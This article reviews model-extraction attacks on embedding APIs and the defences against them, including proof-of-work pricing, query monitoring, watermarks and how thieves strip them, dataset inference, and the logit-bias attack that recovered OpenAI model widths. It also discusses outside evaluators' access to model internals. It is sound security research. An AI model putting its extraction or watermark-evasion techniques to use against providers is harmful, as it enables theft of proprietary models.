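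BESA is still good evidence that a provider cannot rely on top-*k*, rounding or noise to keep information from an attacker who prepares for these defences. Ren and colleagues did not test BESA against B4B, whose noise changes as the attack proceeds. They suggest countering BESA by limiting each customer's query rate and looking for suspicious accounts.

### Making queries cost more

A provider can also leave the vectors intact but make suspected attackers do more computation to get them. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) applies this defence to classifiers. Before releasing an answer, the server sends the customer a string of characters to which the customer must add an ending. A hash function turns the completed string into seemingly random bits, the first *k* of which must be zeros. Finding a suitable ending takes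 the customer 2^*k* attempts on average, but the server can check it with a single calculation.

The puzzles get harder when an account's queries reveal more than an honest customer's would. To estimate this, the provider trains many classifiers on separate parts of its data and has them vote on each query. When they disagree, the answer reveals more about the training data, so the provider counts the query more heavily.

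On SVHN, 24,000 queries from an honest customer took 859 seconds with the puzzles and 833 without them. The same number of ImageNet photographs, sent by an attacker using Knockoff Nets, took 33,413 seconds, about 40 times as long as without the puzzles. But the puzzles added little time for an attacker with images like the classifier's training data. On CIFAR10, one such attacker needed 163 seconds instead of 132 for 8,000 queries and obtained a copy with 91.7% accuracy.

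The 40-fold delay also amounts to only about nine hours on one computer, or about $7 at the GPU rental price used earlier. The provider could set harder puzzles, but any honest customer mistaken for an attacker would have to solve them too.

This method doesn't carry over directly to encoders. Dziedzic and colleagues explain in their paper on stealing encoders that an embedding contains no class votes from which to estimate how much a query reveals. The provider also can't easily describe an honest customer's queries, because almost any input could belong to a legitimate task.

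Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a provider could use B4B's coverage measure to set a price, a puzzle or a waiting time instead of adding noise, though they did not test these options. A customer with a broad collection would then pay more, solve a harder puzzle or wait longer, but would still get accurate vectors, and there would be no noise for BESA to remove.

The surcharge would have to be steep, since even ten times the normal price would have raised the bill for stealing Clarifai's encoder only from $16 to $160, and the bill for OpenAI's embeddings from $88 to $880. Without noise, an attacker could also combine accounts more easily, by solving exactly for the affine map between two accounts' vectors and then splitting the queries among many accounts so that each stays in the cheap range. Switching to binary vectors would make this harder, but honest customers would lose accuracy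 again.

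## Detecting extraction and proving that an encoder was copied

A provider can watch for theft instead of altering its vectors, which keeps them accurate. If it spots an attack early from the queries, it can close the account before the attacker has enough vectors to train a good copy. If it misses the attack and a rival later sells a suspiciously similar encoder, the provider has to prove that the rival's encoder is a copy, possibly using only that encoder's outputs.

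### Why an attacker's queries look ordinary

PRADA (2019), a well-known detector for attacks on classifiers, examines the distances between a customer's queries. For honest customers, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Early attacks distorted the curve because they created many queries by slightly altering previous ones. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that such detectors fail when the attacker sends only natural images, which are all that StolenEncoder needs. The provider of a traffic-sign classifier could also flag customers who send pictures of food, but this kind of check is less useful for encoders because customers use them for all kinds of images.

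Some attackers, such as those who use Cont-Steal or RDA's default settings, send many versions of one image. The provider can detect this by storing each customer's past vectors and checking whether a new one is unusually close to an old one. Dziedzic and colleagues made this check more accurate by comparing the outputs of the projection head, where pretraining had made versions of the same image similar. With cosine similarity and a threshold of 0.5, the check missed 21% of repeated images and wrongly flagged 16% of unrelated ones. Raising the threshold to 0.55 reduced false alarms to 7% but increased misses to 34%.

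These error rates are too high to justify closing an account after one match, but an attacker who sends ten crops each of 2,500 images gives the provider many chances to detect repeats. Dziedzic and colleagues also tried replacing the vectors of suspected repeats with strong noise. The copy's accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from about 53% to between 41% and 46%, while an honest customer's accuracy fell by about two points at most.

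The attacker can avoid this check by sending each image only once. StolenEncoder does this already, and RDA can do it with a small loss in quality. An attacker who needs several versions of an image can send them from different accounts, which forces the provider to compare vectors across all its customers.

### Monitoring traffic as a whole

Queries that look ordinary one by one may look unusual together. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested this idea on text queries to language-model APIs. They did not test embedding endpoints. Their detector takes a window of 1,500 queries, embeds each with a small public encoder, and compares the vectors with those of past traffic that the provider believes to be honest. The comparison uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

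$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')}+\overline{k(y,y')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

Here *x* and *x*′ are vectors from the new window, *y* and *y*′ are vectors from past traffic, and *k* is a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as two vectors move apart. The bars stand for averages over pairs. If the average similarity is 0.6 within the new window, 0.5 within past traffic and 0.4 between the two, the result is 0.6 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.3. If both sets come from the same source, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to 0. The provider sets the alarm level by comparing honest windows with each other, so it needs no examples of attacks.

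Across 14 combinations of attack and normal traffic, the detector caught every window that contained only attack queries. It caught 94% of windows when a tenth of the queries came from an attacker and 59% when a twentieth did. It raised false alarms on 0.3% of windows of normal traffic. In its original form, PRADA flagged 52% of honest users and 49% of attackers in the same kind of traffic, which is no better than guessing. SEAT, a detector that looks for pairs of similar queries, flagged 14% of honest users and 15% of attackers.

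The new detector needs records of past traffic that contain no attack queries. When attack queries made up 5% of those records, the false alarm rate rose to 63%. An attacker can also choose queries that resemble normal traffic. In one test where 5% of queries came from the attacker, this lowered detection from 84% to 70%, but it also reduced the copied classifier's accuracy from 76% to 67%.

These results may not carry over to embedding endpoints. In most of the tests, normal traffic came from a single task, such as classifying film reviews, and attack queries came from elsewhere, such as Wikipedia. Normal traffic to an embedding endpoint is more varied. Tamber and colleagues copied OpenAI's and Cohere's encoders with web passages and search queries, which an honest search company would also send. A customer with an unusual collection, such as patents, might trigger a false alarm in every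 window. Even a customer with typical texts who embedded as many as that attack used would fill about 6,100 windows and, at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, cause about 18 false alarms.

### Watermarks in image encoders

A provider can build a secret behaviour, called a watermark, into its encoder and later test for it in a suspected copy to prove theft. The watermark must transfer to the copy through the returned vectors alone.

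Sha and colleagues tested a backdoor as a watermark. They trained the target so that any image carrying a certain trigger pattern would end up in a class of the provider's choice. The watermark rate is the share of trigger images for which this happens:

| Downstream task | Target | Cont-Steal copy | Unmarked encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 0.998 | 0.130 | 0.095 |
| STL10 | 0.999 | 0.034 | 0.111 |
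| SVHN | 0.999 | 0.303 | 0.103 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.999 | 0.061 | 0.099 |

The watermark mostly disappears because the attacker's images don't contain the trigger, and the returned vectors therefore never show the response to it. Only the SVHN copy differs clearly from the unmarked encoder. Two of the copies score lower than the unmarked encoder, so a difference of a few points, as on CIFAR10, is not evidence of theft.

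Cong, He and Zhang (2022), in *SSLGuard*, try to make the watermark survive by simulating the theft while they add it. The provider needs 100 private images, a trigger pattern that covers 35% of each image, a secret vector of 256 random numbers, and a small decoder network. Each round of training has three steps:

1. A stand-in for the thief's copy, the shadow encoder, learns to imitate the marked encoder on ordinary images.
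2. The provider adjusts the trigger and the decoder so that trigger images lead to the secret vector through the marked encoder and the shadow encoder, but not through the original encoder.
3. The provider adjusts the marked encoder to strengthen the watermark while keeping its vectors for ordinary images close to the original's.

To test a suspect encoder, the provider feeds it the trigger images and decodes the resulting vectors. An image counts as a hit if its decoded vector has a cosine similarity above 0.5 to the secret vector. The provider claims a copy if more than half of the images are hits. For random vectors of 256 numbers, the similarity has a standard deviation of 1/√256, or about 0.06, so 0.5 is eight standard deviations from zero. The unmarked encoders produced no hits.

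Cong and colleagues report that the watermark survives theft as well as added noise, pruning and fine-tuning. But their simulated thief matches vectors by cosine similarity, and a real one might use a contrastive loss instead. A thief could also shuffle the numbers in every vector in the same way before selling access to the copy. Customers would hardly notice, because the similarities between vectors would stay the same, but the watermark's decoder would receive scrambled input. Cong and colleagues do not include shuffling in their list of removal attacks.

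Dziedzic and colleagues watermark an encoder without using triggers. They choose a private augmentation, in this case rotation, and train the encoder together with a small predictor that uses the vector to tell whether the image was rotated by less or more than 180 degrees. The vectors returned for ordinary queries then carry the watermark, because every vector contains some information about orientation. The predictor was right about 50% of the time on an independent encoder and between 54% and 64% of the time on copies made without rotated queries. When the thief's queries also included rotated images, the predictor was right up to 79% of the time.

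A t-test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the suspect were no better than the independent encoder. In the CIFAR10 experiments, a copy made with 10,000 queries was 7 points better than the independent encoder, with a t-value of 9.8 and a p-value of 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. With 50,000 queries, the gap was 11 points and the p-value was about 10⁻²¹.

The method assumes that encoders trained independently don't contain the same information and that the thief can't guess the augmentation. Rotation is risky on both counts because some developers have pretrained encoders to predict rotations. The provider must also train or retrain the encoder with the predictor, which is expensive for a large model.

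### Watermarks in text embeddings

For text, researchers have mostly put the watermark into the returned vectors, so the provider doesn't have to retrain anything. EmbMarker (2023) uses a secret vector *w* and 20 secret trigger words, each of which occurs in 0.5% to 1% of texts. If a text contains trigger words, the endpoint mixes the secret vector into its embedding *e* and scales the result *e*′ to length 1:

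$$e' = \frac{(1-u)\,e+u\,w}{\lVert (1-u)\,e+u\,w\rVert}$$

The weight *u* grows by 0.25 with each trigger word, up to 1. If *e* is (0.6, 0.8), the secret vector *w* is (1, 0) and the text contains one trigger word, the mixture is (0.7, 0.6), or (0.76, 0.65) after scaling. Its similarity to *w* therefore rises from 0.6 to 0.76. An encoder trained on such vectors learns to move the vectors of texts with trigger words towards *w*. The provider checks a suspected copy by sending it texts full of trigger words and texts without any, then comparing how similar the two groups of vectors are to *w*.

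The watermark moves every marked vector towards the same point, which a thief can exploit. In the CSE attack (clustering, selection, elimination), the thief groups the returned vectors into clusters and compares them with those of a public encoder. Pairs of texts whose distance differs suspiciously between the two encoders probably carry the watermark. The thief then removes the main directions that these vectors share. WARDEN (2024) counters this by using several secret vectors, each with its own trigger words, so there is no longer a single direction to remove.

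A thief can also evade trigger words by paraphrasing each text before sending it, which removes many of them but still yields a vector for roughly the same meaning. WET (2025) therefore uses no trigger words and multiplies every embedding by a secret matrix. To check a suspected copy, the provider applies the inverse transformation to the copy's embeddings and compares the results with the original, unmarked ones. The drawback is that the matrix changes the embeddings a lot, leaving their cosine similarity to the originals at only about 0.28.

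*From Essence to Defense* (Li, Li and colleagues, December 2025) introduced SemMark, which divides the embedding space into 64 regions with the same kind of hashing that B4B uses and watermarks only the vectors in half of them. A small network computes a different *w* for each embedding, and *u* lies between 0.25 and 0.30. The marked vectors have a similarity of 0.94 to 0.97 to the originals, and adding the watermark takes about half a millisecond per text. To test a suspect model, the provider sends it 500 ordinary texts whose embeddings fall in marked regions and 500 whose embeddings fall in unmarked ones, then checks whether the suspect's vectors are closer to their watermark signals in the marked regions.

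Li and colleagues compared SemMark with earlier watermarks by training BERT-based copies on marked vectors from an older OpenAI encoder. Besides CSE, they tried two attacks of their own. In one, the thief trains a classifier to recognise verification queries and answers them with random vectors. In the other, the thief shortens the stolen vectors from 1,536 numbers to 1,024 before training the copy. The table shows whether the provider could still verify the watermark on four collections of text:

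| Watermark | No attack | CSE | Random answers | Shorter vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmbMarker | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| WARDEN | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| WET | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SemMark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The thief's classifier recognised at least 98% of texts stuffed with trigger words. CSE reduced the copies' accuracy by three to seven points on film reviews and by less than two on the other collections, so the thief can remove a watermark with fairly little loss of accuracy.

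SemMark still detects copying when the thief gives random answers, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. On a collection of e-mails, the thief's classifier recognised 62% of SemMark's verification texts. The average gap in similarity between marked and unmarked regions fell from 5.95 points to 0.13, hardly more than unmarked vectors can produce by chance, yet the p-value stayed below 10⁻¹⁰. Li and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which picks up any difference between two distributions, so the low p-value may reflect the thief's random answers rather than the watermark.

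Another experiment with SemMark shows how a badly designed watermark can lead to false accusations. It replaced SemMark's network with a single fixed secret vector and tested a copy trained on unmarked vectors. The test falsely detected a watermark on all four collections, with p-values from below 0.01 to below 10⁻¹⁰. Texts in different regions have different meanings, so some are naturally closer to any given vector than others. With the network in place, the p-values for unmarked vectors were all above 0.17.

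### Dataset inference

A provider that never added a watermark can try dataset inference, which uses the training data as the signature. An encoder's outputs differ slightly between images it was trained on and new ones, and a copy inherits some of this difference. The effect is weak in self-supervised encoders, and Dziedzic and colleagues found no significant difference when they compared loss values on training and new images.

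Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*, got a stronger signal from the distribution of the vectors. An arbitrator splits the provider's training images into two parts, runs the first part through the suspect encoder, and fits a Gaussian mixture (a sum of bell-shaped distributions) to the resulting vectors. The arbitrator then measures how well the mixture predicts the suspect's vectors for the second part and for new images of the same kind. If it predicts the training images' vectors significantly better (p < 0.05), the arbitrator concludes that the suspect is a copy. Otherwise the test is inconclusive.

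They tested copies made with four different sets of query images, and two independent encoders for each target:

| Target trained on | p-values for four copies | p-values for two independent encoders |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.040 | 0.30 and 0.37 |
| SVHN | 6 × 10⁻⁴¹ to 0.0098 | 0.48 and 0.62 |
| ImageNet | 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.075 and 0.54 |

The test identified all 12 copies and flagged none of the six independent encoders. Some results were close to the threshold, as the least obvious copy had a p-value of 0.040 and one independent encoder had 0.075. A stricter threshold of 0.01 would have missed two copies.

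Copies made with few queries are harder to catch. With 5,000 queries to the ImageNet encoder, the p-value was between 0.07 and 0.99, depending on the images queried. It usually fell with more queries, but not steadily. With CIFAR10 images it was about 10⁻²⁰ at 10,000 queries, 0.09 at 30,000 and 10⁻⁴ at 50,000. Swings this large suggest that a single p-value is not very reliable.

Shuffling the numbers in a copy's vectors, inserting zeros or applying a linear transformation did not hide the copy from this test. These changes do defeat the simpler check of directly comparing the two encoders' vectors for the same images. The average cosine similarity was between 0.39 and 0.95 for unaltered copies and below 0.01 for independent encoders, but shuffling or inserting zeros pushed it close to zero for copies too.

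Fine-tuning may hide a copy better. Sha and colleagues continued training a Cont-Steal copy on a downstream task and measured its similarity to the target. The estimated mutual information, roughly how much one encoder's vectors reveal about the other's, fell from 0.41 to 0.17, compared with 0.11 for an independent encoder. Cosine similarity fell from 0.39 to zero. Sha and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning disables dataset inference, but their table reports only similarity scores. It gives no p-values from the dataset inference test, which can still work when cosine similarity is zero.

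Dziedzic and colleagues also assume that the arbitrator has full access to the provider's private training data and to both encoders. The new images used in the test must come from the same distribution as the training images, and even a standard research dataset can fail this condition. The official training and test images of SVHN differ systematically, so the researchers had to pool them and split them again. A company that compared training photographs from 2021 with new ones from 2026 could easily accuse a rival that had copied nothing.

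### What a positive test proves

In the rotation test, a p-value of 10⁻¹⁴ rules out only the choice of test images as an explanation for the difference between the suspect and one particular honest encoder. It doesn't account for how much honest encoders differ from each other. To find the rate of false accusations, researchers would have to run the same test on many independently trained encoders and count how often it comes out positive.

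None of the studies described here measured the rate of false accusations on a large scale. Dataset inference made none in six comparisons, but a test with a true rate of 39% would still have a 5% chance of that result. Even a rate of 5%, the test's nominal limit, is a problem for a provider that checks many rivals. If it tests 100 encoders and one is a copy, it can expect about five false accusations alongside the correct one.

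A positive result can also have an innocent explanation. Dataset inference detects knowledge of the training data, so an encoder that an honest developer trained on the same images could test positive. The six independent encoders were all trained on other datasets, so they do not test this case. Many large encoders are trained on public images from the web, which makes such overlap likely. A watermark is more specific because it indicates that the suspect encoder learned from marked vectors, but its developer may have downloaded them after a paying customer published them.

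The provider should also deposit its triggers, secret vectors and decoder with a third party before any dispute. Otherwise it could search for a secret that fits the suspect encoder and present it as a watermark. Every test requires access to the suspect encoder, so a company that uses a stolen one only internally may never be tested.

None of these studies reports a court case or contract dispute in which anyone used such a test. Dziedzic and colleagues imagine law enforcement as the arbitrator, and Zhao and colleagues say the legal implications of model extraction are underexplored. A provider that wants to enforce its terms would have a stronger case with both a positive watermark test and query logs showing that the suspect's developer collected the vectors.

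## How an embedding relates to a model's hidden states

All the attacks described so far use only the embedding, the vector that an encoder returns. To compute it, the encoder produces many other vectors, called hidden states or activations, which stay on the provider's servers. The embedding summarizes some of these hidden states, and in some encoders it is itself a hidden state.

### From hidden states to one vector

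Most recent text encoders are transformers, which split a text into tokens and give each token a starting vector. Each layer then updates every token's vector, using a mechanism called attention to bring in information from other tokens. A hidden state is the vector for one token after one layer, and the model's width is the number of entries in that vector.

EmbeddingGemma, an open encoder that Google released in 2025, has 24 layers and a width of 768. Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2025), in *EmbeddingGemma*, describe how it makes an embedding:

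1. The last layer produces one vector of 768 numbers for each token.
2. Pooling combines these vectors into one, here by averaging them, as in the BERT copies described earlier.
3. A projection multiplies the average by one matrix, which expands it to 3,072 numbers, and then by another, which brings it back to 768.
4. A user who wants a shorter embedding can truncate it to the first 512, 256 or 128 numbers.

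Many encoders also scale the result to length 1. *X-Embedding* (2026), which describes an encoder for patents, combines truncation and scaling in one formula:

$$z_m = \frac{v_{1:m}}{\lVert v_{1:m}\rVert}$$

Here *v*₁:ₘ stands for the first *m* numbers of the vector *v*. Truncation works because developers train the encoder with a separate loss for each length, so that the first numbers are useful on their own. According to OpenAI, the first 256 numbers from text-embedding-3-large outperform all 1,536 numbers from an older encoder on a standard benchmark.

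Suppose a model uses no projection, and its last layer gives the three tokens of a text the vectors (2, 0, 1), (0, 3, 1) and (1, 0, 4). Their average is (1, 1, 2). Keeping only the first two numbers gives (1, 1), and scaling that to unit length gives about (0.71, 0.71).

The embedding omits most of what the network computed. The user never sees the vectors from the earlier layers. Averaging removes the record of which vector belonged to which token, so three copies of (1, 1, 2) would have given the same result. Some information about word order survives because attention has already mixed it into the vectors. Truncation drops the third number and scaling drops the length, so an average of (5, 5, −3) would also have become (0.71, 0.71).

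EmbeddingGemma's projection, by contrast, may discard no information. Applying its two matrices in sequence is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns. If that matrix is invertible, the full-length embedding before scaling contains the same information as the average hidden state, in different coordinates.

Alibaba's Qwen3 encoders add a marker at the end of the text and use the last layer's hidden state for that marker as the embedding, instead of an average (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Qwen3 Embedding*). A token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so the marker is the only position that reflects the whole text. The largest version has 36 layers, and its embedding of 4,096 numbers is the marker's hidden state from the last one, apart from any truncation and scaling.

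The best pooling method depends on the model. *M3DR* (2025) compares two methods in encoders built from Gemma 3 for searching document images. Using the last token's vector scored 49.3 on nDCG@5, and averaging all the tokens' vectors scored 35.9. In EmbeddingGemma, attention runs in both directions, so every token's vector can reflect the whole text, and averaging did slightly better than the alternatives.

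### What outsiders know about commercial encoders

Google has published the most detail. In *Gemini Embedding 2*, Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that the encoder started as a copy of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and was trained further with a contrastive loss. It averages the last layer's vectors and multiplies the average by one matrix to produce 3,072 numbers. They do not give the width of the underlying network, so outsiders cannot tell whether the matrix shortens or lengthens the vector.

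OpenAI discloses less about how it produces embeddings. According to its *Embeddings FAQ*, its endpoint also scales shortened embeddings to length 1. But customers don't know which layer the embedding comes from, how OpenAI pools the vectors, or what kind of model it started with. Tamber and colleagues considered a large language model, the encoder half of a T5 model, and a version of BERT adapted to longer texts as possible starting models, but could not settle on one.

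### The size of the difference for a 1,000-token text

An embedding's length is fixed, while the number of hidden states grows with every token. The table shows how many numbers a customer would receive for a text of 1,000 tokens, using the width and depth of the largest Qwen3 encoder for the hidden states:

| What the service returns | Numbers | Multiple of the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding from text-embedding-3-large | 3,072 | 1 |
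| Hidden state of one token at one layer | 4,096 | 1.3 |
| Hidden states of all tokens at one layer | 4,096,000 | 1,333 |
| Hidden states of all tokens at all 36 layers | 147,456,000 | 48,000 |

These multiples overstate the difference in information because the hidden states all come from one text and contain much of the same information. Counting bits overstated the gap between embeddings and labels for the same reason.

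Hidden states can be very useful to someone training a copy. In a model like Qwen3, a token's hidden state doesn't depend on the text after it. Reading one layer for 1,000 tokens therefore gives the customer vectors for 1,000 different texts, which are the first token, the first two tokens and so on. To get a comparable set from an embedding endpoint, the customer would have to send each text separately, for a total of 500,500 tokens, or about 500 times as many.

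### Hidden states behind the output scores

Some services have exposed hidden states without returning any vectors from inside the model. A language model that writes text picks each new token using the last layer's hidden state at the current position. It multiplies this hidden state *h* by an output matrix *W*, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and obtains a score for each possible next token:

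$$z = Wh$$

A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width. Llama 7B, an open model from Meta, has 32,000 possible tokens and a width of 4,096, so 4,096 numbers determine all 32,000 scores.

Two papers from March 2024 showed that a customer can exploit this. One is by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, and the idea behind it is easiest to see in a toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens:

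$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The hidden states (2, 1) and (0, 4) produce the scores (2, 1, 3) and (0, 4, 4). A third hidden state, (4, 6), produces (4, 6, 10), which is twice the first set of scores plus the second. The scores for any prompt are a combination of the first two sets, because they all lie in the same plane. The customer can therefore conclude from the scores alone that the width is 2.

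For a real model, the attacker collects score vectors for many random prompts and makes them the columns of a matrix *Q*. If *H* contains the corresponding hidden states, then *Q* = *WH*, and the rank of *Q* (the number of independent directions among its columns) can't exceed the width. Once the attacker has more prompts than the width, the rank normally equals it. Rounding errors slightly obscure the rank, so the attacker uses a singular value decomposition, which measures how far the vectors extend in each independent direction, and looks for a sudden drop in the values. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came after the 2,047th value. The largest error among six open models was on GPT-2 Small, where the attack found a width of 757 instead of 768. Carlini and colleagues showed that this model uses only 757 dimensions.

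The same decomposition gives the attacker the output matrix in the form *WG*, where *G* is an unknown invertible matrix. More queries cannot determine *G* in this way, since

$$Wh = (WG)(G^{-1}h)$$

A model with the output matrix *WG* and the hidden states *G*⁻¹*h* would return exactly the same scores.

An attacker who knows *WG* and sees the full scores for a new prompt can use this equation to solve for *G*⁻¹*h*. A service that returns complete score vectors therefore reveals the last layer's hidden state for the current position, in unknown but fixed coordinates. In the toy model, the first two scores are the hidden state itself.

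### Getting the scores from a real API

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned all the scores. OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose, for example to stop the model from using a word.

The attacker combined the two features. Adding a large bias *B* to four tokens pushes them into the top five, next to the token that was already the likeliest. If *y*ᵢ is the log-probability of one of the four and *y*ᵣ that of the likeliest token, then

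$$z_i - z_r = y_i - y_r - B$$

If adding a bias of 20 to a token's score puts it 13 above the most likely token's score, its real score is 7 below. Each query yields four scores this way, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. An attacker who wants only the width of the hidden states needs scores for slightly more tokens than that width.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models:

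| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. For ada and babbage, the stolen matrices differed from the real ones by less than 0.001 per weight on average, after the researchers had used the real weights to find the best *G*.

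The attack recovered only a small part of each model. In Llama 7B, the output matrix holds about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the layer before it, because the attack's simple algebra fails on the network's nonlinear steps. An attacker can't run the model with *WG* alone, and the researchers found no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. Someone who wants a working copy would get much more from spending $286 to copy an embedding endpoint.

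### How the providers responded

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about the attack in December 2023. According to their blog post *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its API after the usual 90 days and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both restricted queries that combine a bias with log-probabilities. Companies that had never offered a bias, such as Anthropic, were not vulnerable.

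The attack is still possible under this restriction, but it takes more queries. An attacker who can only set a bias can adjust it until a different token ranks first, then work out the scores from the size of the adjustment. The best version took 3.7 queries per score, about 15 times as many as before.

OpenAI's later reasoning models withhold log-probabilities altogether. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user quotes the error message that GPT-5 models return in response to requests for log-probabilities. A user in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, dates the change to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Neither thread establishes that OpenAI made the change because of the attack.

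Where log-probabilities are still available, they can reveal other details. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues determined from a single API call which number format a model uses. They found that GPT-4 computes its scores in 32-bit precision, while GPT-4o uses a 16-bit format.

### A second team, and a use for auditors

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently discovered the same weakness and reported it in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, also from March 2024. They collected nearly 6,000 score vectors from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are traditionally powers of two and faulty outputs could only have raised the count. That argument is weaker than it looked, because babbage-002's width,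 1,536, is not a power of two.

Finlayson and colleagues were less worried about theft than Carlini and colleagues. The space in which a model's scores lie works as a signature, and in their tests it differed even between successive versions of a model saved during training. Customers could use it to check whether a provider has changed a model unannounced or is selling someone else's open model as its own. Finlayson and colleagues therefore suggest that providers may want to keep this access open.

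A customer could try the same rank test on an embedding endpoint, although none of the papers described here reports doing so. If the network behind Gemini Embedding 2 had a width of 2,048, its embeddings of 3,072 numbers would all lie in a space of 2,048 dimensions, or 2,049 if the projection also adds a constant. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 would not hide this, because it leaves each vector's direction unchanged. A few thousand short texts would be enough to find the width, unless it were 3,072 or more, in which case the customer would learn only that it was at least 3,072.

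### How far an embedding endpoint exposes hidden states

An embedding endpoint returns one vector per text, taken from the model's last layer of hidden states. In most cases, the vector is an average of those states or the state of a single token. A projection sometimes follows, but it hides little because it only changes the coordinates unless it also shortens the vector. The largest Qwen3 encoder applies only scaling.

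The model behind the endpoint also usually differs from one that writes text. Its developers trained it to produce vectors for comparing inputs, and a copy of it can't hold a conversation. But an encoder can start from a model that writes text. Schechter Vera and colleagues compared two encoders that started from Gemma 3 with one that started from random weights and had the same final training. The two based on Gemma 3 scored 59.7 and 60.4 on a broad multilingual benchmark, while the one that started from random weights scored 45.2. Much of these embeddings' usefulness therefore came from a model that had learned to write text, and someone who copies the encoder gets some of that benefit.

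In newer designs, the distinction between embeddings and hidden states is even less clear. Some encoders for document images skip pooling and keep one vector for every patch of the page. *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026) includes an encoder that lets the user take the embedding from an earlier layer, which cut computing time by about half in one measurement. *One Model Is Enough* (2026) describes a small network that turns the hidden states of a text-writing model into embeddings, so the model needs no separate encoder for search. If an API returned these embeddings, the small network's attention layers would make them harder to trace back to the hidden states than a simple average would be.

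## What encoder theft implies for services that expose activations

Interpretability researchers need a model's activations, also called hidden states, to study how it works inside. A few services let outsiders read activations without receiving the model's weights. Since a customer can copy an encoder from one vector per text, a company might hesitate to give anyone thousands per text.

### Services for open models

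The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University in the US, runs large open-weight models for researchers who lack the hardware. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues described it in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024). Researchers use a Python library called nnsight to specify which hidden states to read or change. The library sends these instructions to NDIF's server, which carries them out while the model runs and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. These values can be raw activations or a single number computed from them.

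In December 2024, the interpretability company Goodfire opened a commercial API called Ember that let customers read and adjust features inside open Llama models. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to something recognisable, such as legal language. Goodfire now sells a platform called Silico.

The comparison with encoder theft matters only for closed models, because anyone can already download an open model's weights and compute every activation. The outsiders who might see a closed model's activations are mostly safety evaluators.

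### What outside evaluators can see

Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026, that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Such access could include activations, since some Anthropic employees do interpretability research, but the phrase "employee-like" doesn't establish that it does. A month earlier, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what information such evaluators should have.

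OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes much of what OpenAI wrote about their access, and two of the assessors have published descriptions of their own:

| Assessor | Subject | Access described |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to escape their developers' control | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, monitoring records |
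| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | "Model internals" |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sampled checkpoints, transcripts, monitoring records |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts |

Goodfire's entry is the only one that suggests access to activations, since "model internals" almost certainly includes them. Access to a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, doesn't necessarily include activations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer can offer checkpoints through an API in the same way as finished models.

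Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Of the assessors, Goodfire has the clearest access to internals, and its reports are the least directed at the public.

The other arrangements are narrower than what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the programme with his offer of "employee level" access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its six-week pilot doesn't provide that level of access.

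### Why encoder theft is a warning

Companies sold embeddings to anyone with a payment card, and researchers used them to make fairly good copies of the encoders for between $16 and about $300. Most defences that altered the embeddings harmed honest customers at least as much as thieves. The more promising defences, poisoning and B4B, relied on assumptions about the attacker or the customers that may not hold.

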